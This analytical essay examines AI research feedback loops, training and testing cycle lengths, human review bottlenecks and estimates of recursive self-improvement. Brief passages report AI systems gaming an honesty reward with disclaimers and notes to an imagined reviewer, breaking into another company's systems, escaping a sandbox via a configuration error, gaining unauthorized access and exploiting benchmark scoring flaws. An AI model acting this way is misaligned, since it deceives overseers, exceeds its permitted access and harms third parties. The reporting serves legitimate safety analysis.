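After pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and can change its behaviour within days. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

The length of a full training run varies widely. Among the game-playing systems in Epoch AI's list, AlphaZero trained for one day and OpenAI Five for 296 days. The training times of these older systems are weak evidence of how long a present-day language model needs.

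Reinforcement learning also requires *environments*, which are practice tasks with a way to score the results. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Software checked them first, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged. In April the company stopped changing its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of them. AI can help write and check environments, but producing them faster doesn't shorten the cycle if people can't sort out the faulty ones.

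### Pretraining

Pretraining runs for the largest language models grew longer until about 2023, then stayed at around three months in the examples below, which come from Epoch's list.

| Model | Published | Training time (days) | Computation (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 0.015 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 2.4 |
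| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 17 |

Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If GPT-4's training time had grown at that rate, a run would have taken six months by the time of Grok 3. Grok 3 took three months, despite using about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. Some runs took longer, such as Falcon-180B's 180 days in 2023, but that model used much less computation. The list ends in July 2025, so it doesn't show whether three months is still typical.

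Epoch also estimates the longest run that makes economic sense. Suppose a developer must finish on a fixed date and can choose only when to start. Starting a month earlier adds a month of training, but means using older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a steady rate g, the value of a run of length D is proportional to:

D × e^(−g × D)

This is greatest when D is 1/g. Epoch's central estimates are that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. Together these give a g of about 1.4 per year and a longest run of 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's own central estimate (range 6.1 to 14.2 months).

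AI could shorten pretraining by lowering this limit. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips kept improving at the present rate, the longest sensible run would be about a month. Developers would then have to use more chips at once or train each model with less computation.

### Testing a finished model

Testing can add several weeks before a launch. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed this 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). The assessment combined automated tests with work by experts. AI can run more automated tests at once, but someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough for a release.

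### Chips and data centres

The loops that depend on hardware are much slower. Forethought estimates delays of many months for new chip technology and years for new factories. A chip design that existing factories can already make is quicker to introduce, because no one has to adapt the factories first.

New chips also replace old ones gradually. Epoch AI finds that a chip design stays in use for training leading models for a median of 2.7 years. This suggests that a better design improves only part of the available computing power at first. The figure doesn't measure how long a chip takes to design.

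Developers don't always have to wait for a complete new data centre. Epoch AI thinks they can add new chips to a training run under way, with some engineering effort, or spread a run across several sites. AI could help plan both, but construction, power supply and chip deliveries would still be constraints.

The table sets out where AI can save time most easily in each loop.

| Loop | Typical or reported length | What AI can speed up | What the loop waits for |
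|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Minutes to a day or more, depending on the test | Writing the code | Test tasks |
| Single experiment | Hours to weeks | Planning, coding and analysis | Computation |
| Reinforcement learning | Days for a visible change | Making and checking environments | Computation and human decisions |
| Pretraining | About three months | Finding more efficient methods | Computation |
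| Testing and release | Several weeks | Automated tests and fixes | Expert and management decisions |
| Data centre | Varies with the site | Design and planning | Construction, power and chips |
| New chip technology | Many months | Chip design | Factory changes and production |
| New chip factory | Years | Planning and, later, robotic labour | Construction and equipment |

### Does human review set a minimum?

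As AI speeds up the other steps, human review could become the slowest part of a software loop. He et al. studied this at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, not an AI laboratory. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code.

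Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI tools may not explain the whole increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers before and after they began using AI and allows for company-wide changes, is a factor of 1.46. The gain grew from about 12% when a developer first used AI to a doubling of output after about nine months. The models also improved during those months, and the study couldn't separate that effect from the effect of longer use.

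The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much work. Pull requests written with AI took about 22% longer from start to finish than others by the same person in the same month, after adjusting for size. So we can't infer from a rising number of code changes that the feedback loop has become shorter.

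The company handled the extra work mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer pull requests. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate misses many defects, including code that is hard to maintain.

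Human review was thus partly a choice at this company, not a fixed minimum. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute about how much human review to remove. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while others want a person to be accountable at every step. An AI laboratory that adopted StrongDM's rule might shorten its cycle, but it would have to rely on automated checks to catch serious mistakes. Human checks can also fail, as at Anthropic, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

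### The 2026 training pauses

Safety and security work lengthened the cycle at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. After AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back a larger run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later update.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

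Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers had temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Moving staff like this can slow research even if training runs continue.

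If both of OpenAI's pauses delayed the same model, the total delay was 25 days. That is more than a quarter of a three-month training run, but less than 5% of the 18-month cycle in Davidson's retraining example. If AI shortened that cycle to four and a half months, 25 days would be 18% of it.

Some of the extra time will remain after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computation as the AI activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, an experiment limited by computation would take about 20% longer. OpenAI also requires its strictest security for in-house work with Astra, so unfinished security work can delay the model's use in research as well as its public release.

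AI can speed up some of the security work. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found flaws the company had not known about. Outside checks take longer. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood Research found in a separate review, but the two organisations had not yet verified the fixes.

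## Is any AI feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

No published measurement shows an AI feedback loop with a gain above 1, but nobody has ruled one out. The best evidence on fast loops comes from experiments that hold the underlying model fixed and let an agent improve the software around it. Only rough calculations exist for the whole research process, including the training of new models. The most detailed one puts the gain below 1, but a few plausible changes to its inputs would put it above 1.

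### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so this version tests each change instead. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it. If the result can still edit code, it joins the archive.

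A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned, for example, to edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

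The most useful evidence for estimating the gain is a comparison run in which the original agent made all the modifications. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents, which means the loop had a gain above zero. We can't tell whether the gain was above 1, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept progressing.

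At least in this case, progress in the fast loop also carried over when the slow loop produced a new model. The agents had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes a better programmer is also better at producing better programmers. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that scores an agent by all its descendants, which is closer to measuring the feedback loop's gain.

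### The ignition test

A more recent experiment directly tested whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system built by their company, Weco AI. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. The system keeps the rewrite if the inner agent's results on hidden data improve.

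In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the inner agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Those seven came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they became rarer after the first few but did not stop. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites. The gains seem to be real, since the final agent also did better on four outside benchmarks. On another set of tasks, it exploited flaws in its scoring in 32% of cases, down from 55%.

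The final agent also beat the company's own production agent, which had a grade of 0.749 after two years of human work. Because the production agent was the outer agent throughout, the loop's eight days of progress relied on those two years of work and can't be counted as equivalent to them. The improved agents never took over the rewriting, so this run shows how much a fixed improver can achieve, but not what happens when improvements feed back.

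Srikanth and colleagues then closed the loop once, in an "ignition test". They started from the agent at step 47 and ran the process for another 50 steps. That agent was its own improver in three runs, and the production agent was the improver in three others. The average final grade was 0.780 for the self-improving runs and 0.782 for the others. The self-improving runs got close to their final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs of each kind are too few to rule out chance. More runs would have been too expensive.

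Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. We would expect this if the tasks and the fixed models limited the grade more than the improver's quality did. A better test for our purposes would use the original agent, the step 47 agent and the final agent as improvers, and check whether each produces larger improvements than the one before.

### Agents that improve training

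In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the code that trains a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes, and kept the change only if the model got better at predicting text. Over two days it ran about 700 experiments and found some 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Together they cut the time to train a somewhat larger model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

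That makes training about 12% more efficient, or a sixth of a doubling. At Eth and Davidson's estimate of one doubling every six months, this would be about a month of progress in two days if the same gains were available for leading models, which nobody has shown. Small models that train in minutes are also the easiest case for an automated search, because each test takes so little compute.

More importantly, the loop wasn't closed. The agent ran on a large language model, and the small model it improved was far too weak to replace it, so finding improvements didn't make the agent any better at finding more.

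Engineers at Meta use a similar system to write *kernels*, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels for advertising models that run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as standard versions. But it describes their performance as competitive with that of kernels experts write by hand, so the main benefit over skilled engineers is that the work takes hours instead of weeks. The chip's capacity also limits how much faster a kernel can get. A kernel that already uses half of that capacity can at most double in speed.

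*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes another experiment in which the easy improvements ran out. An agent tried to improve the design of a neural network. Its first six ideas brought very large gains, most of the next seven helped a little, and only a few of the following 29 helped. The agent kept proposing plausible variations without recognizing that it had exhausted this kind of change. Progress resumed only after a person allowed it to try other kinds of change.

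### What a plateau can tell us

These results fit Ord's expectation that loops which change only the scaffold will run out of useful improvements. There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect this, which *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) sets out. If quality can never exceed some maximum, then:

sum of all future gains ≤ maximum quality − present quality

A fixed model probably limits the total gain, so in an endless series of improvements the gains would eventually have to shrink towards zero. But that limit might be far away, and a scaffold that gives the agent new kinds of changes to try can keep the gains from shrinking for some time.

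Benchmark scores have a maximum, so progress can appear to plateau as they approach it. Suppose an agent's odds of solving a task (the ratio of successes to failures) quadruple with each round of improvement. Starting from 20%, its score goes to 50%, 80% and 94%. The gains are 30, 30 and 14 points, so progress seems to slow even though the odds quadruple each time. We therefore can't estimate the gain per cycle by comparing successive rises in a percentage score.

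Some plateaus also end without human help. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a group of agents that supervised the training of a small language model. The model's accuracy stalled at just under 30%, then reached 41.6% after the agents changed the training. As in Karpathy's experiment, the model they improved wasn't the one doing the research.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that most published results describe models that have since been replaced, and recommends retesting each negative finding with every new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, used a 2024 model, so its results are weak evidence about how long a current model could keep improving its own scaffold.

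### The whole research loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, estimates the strength of the loop that includes new models. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms.

The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, after one trip round the loop, to more than another 1%, progress accelerates even if nobody adds people or computing power. The condition is:

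(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term from growth rates. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. The calculation is like the one for Eth and Davidson's r, except that research effort here includes computing power as well as people.

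For the last term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with a rise of about 0.065 ECI points. They assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect, which gives the term a value of 6.5 on their scale.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

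To see whether the real figure is that high, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Reaching the threshold on average would have required an almost twelvefold rise.

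We can also multiply the three terms, which gives about 0.56. This corresponds to Burtsev's recursive reproduction number, which has the same threshold of 1. At 0.56, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The loop would more than double the effect of any improvement people make, but could not sustain itself.

### How far can we trust the estimate?

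Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the result.

| Changed assumption | Extra research productivity per ECI point | Threshold | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Human labour is only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
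| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% | 1.13 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

The table includes the second and third rows because the fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey of the company's own staff, whereas a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It also covers only the tasks that people do. Research needs computing power too, so a fourfold gain on those tasks is a smaller gain for research as a whole.

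The fourth row tests the use of an average. The early models in the comparison may have helped researchers very little and the recent ones a lot, so the average could be below the threshold while the latest models are above it. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

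The last row uses a 2026 estimate of progress across everything that goes into a model, which is much higher than the 2024 estimate for pretraining they chose. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

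I think the loop was more likely than not below the threshold for most of this period, because the largest number in the calculation is also the most likely to be overestimated. The calculation is much weaker evidence about the newest models.

### Ways the loop could weaken

The three terms can change, and Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which a loop above the threshold could fall back below it. One is that AI might improve only some of a model's algorithms. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing. If AI makes the first stage ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and even a first stage that needed no computing would only double overall efficiency. The result would be a "growth spurt" that ends when the other stage accounts for most of the computing.

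Another is that better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. In an extreme version of this idea, capability depends on training compute, T, and algorithmic efficiency, A, like this:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms make no difference until someone adds computing power. Past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, but this may be because companies expected to keep building larger systems and looked for algorithms that suited those systems. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

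AI could also improve rapidly at a narrow set of skills. Computers can check the results of some kinds of work, such as finding faster algorithms and much of mathematics. A feedback loop could sustain itself on these tasks while AI made little progress on work that is harder to judge, and the loop might then have little effect on the rest of the economy.

Economic growth could strengthen the loop instead. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. The calculation leaves out these loops, partly because they take longer.

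### Why productivity figures are not gains

AI companies publish several figures on how much AI contributes to their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects the ones in the table.

| Reported figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | The amount of code | How much the code improves the next model |
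| Anthropic staff estimate a fourfold productivity gain | The speed of people's tasks | The effect on research that also needs computing power |
| Claude Mythos Preview beat people's research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025 | The quality of single decisions | How much progress a better decision brings |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months | An input to research | What the company got in return |

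All of these suggest that AI is becoming more useful in research, but none measures the gain per cycle. The first problem is that they measure a step in the middle of the loop. A gain per cycle has to compare the same quantity from one cycle to the next, such as an improvement in one model and the improvement it brings about in the next model. Code can pile up before it contributes to the next model, as at the company He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer's workload doubled.

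The strength of the loop also depends on how much more AI helps research when it improves, which is different from how much it helps already. Suppose AI makes research four times as fast, and a more capable model would still make it four times as fast. Progress would be rapid, but the middle term in the condition would be zero, because improving AI further would add nothing to the research effort. A company where AI speeds up research by only 20% could have a stronger loop if each new model added another 20%.

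Finally, the figures come from different periods and none includes cycle length, so an eightfold rise over about two years could come from one large improvement or many small ones.

### Would we notice if a loop crossed the threshold?

A loop just above the threshold looks almost the same as one just below it. Burtsev shows that the growth rate of a small boost passes smoothly through zero as his reproduction number, R, passes 1. Suppose the delay is half a year and research would become about 63% less productive over a year if AI's help stayed the same. A boost to capability then grows 3.3% in a year if R is 1.05, taking 21 years to double, and shrinks 3.3% in a year if R is 0.95. No existing measure of AI research is precise enough to distinguish these two cases.

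Fast progress is also not a reliable sign that the loop can sustain itself, since a laboratory can progress rapidly with R below 1 and slowly with R above 1. Burtsev would instead look at whether each increase in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

A falling doubling time is also ambiguous, because either a higher gain or a shorter cycle can cause it. If the gain is 1.1 and a cycle takes a month, raising the gain to 1.21 halves the doubling time, and so does shortening the cycle to two weeks. Cycle length may soon reach a minimum set by training or testing, and the gain may fall back when easy improvements run out.

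Showing that growth is heading for a singularity is harder still because, as Ord found, whether one occurs depends on the whole course of the process. Suppose the speed of progress rises with the square of capability until AI is a thousand times as capable as today. If that relationship continues, the model has a singularity, but if speed is only proportional to capability from then on, growth becomes exponential. Measurements made before that point could not distinguish the two cases.

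This matters for safety rules that take effect when a company detects an intelligence explosion. A rule that requires proof that growth is singular will never take effect. A limit on how much capability may rise in a month would be easier to apply, because no one would need to know what caused the rise or how it will continue.

### What laboratories could report

Ord suggests governments might require leading AI labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would show whether cycles are getting shorter and how close they are to a possible minimum.

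The reports would need a common definition of delay. A useful one would be the time from when researchers find an improvement to when they begin using a system that includes it, whether or not the public has access. Laboratories would have to report the range of delays for each kind of improvement, not just the average, because the shortest delays matter most when the gain is high.

Generation times would not be enough to calculate the gain. If capability doubles every six months and a cycle takes 18 months, it grows eightfold per cycle. It would be a mistake to read this as a gain of 8, since much of the growth comes from people and from additional chips, which would have contributed without any feedback from AI. To separate these causes, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish three more things:

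- how fast their algorithms are improving, including how much computing they used to train models released since 2024
- how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents
- what share of their technical advances comes from AI

Burtsev would also measure what share of potential improvements survive testing and reach the next system, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how much laboratories benefit from one another's work. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so the two loops sustain themselves together although neither would alone. An inspector who looked at each laboratory separately would miss the combined effect.

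The most informative measurement would come from an experiment in which a laboratory gives several similar research teams the same computing budget and time, randomly assigns each a different generation of AI model, and compares how much they improve an algorithm. That would measure the middle term in the condition, for which there is now almost no evidence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such trials would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.
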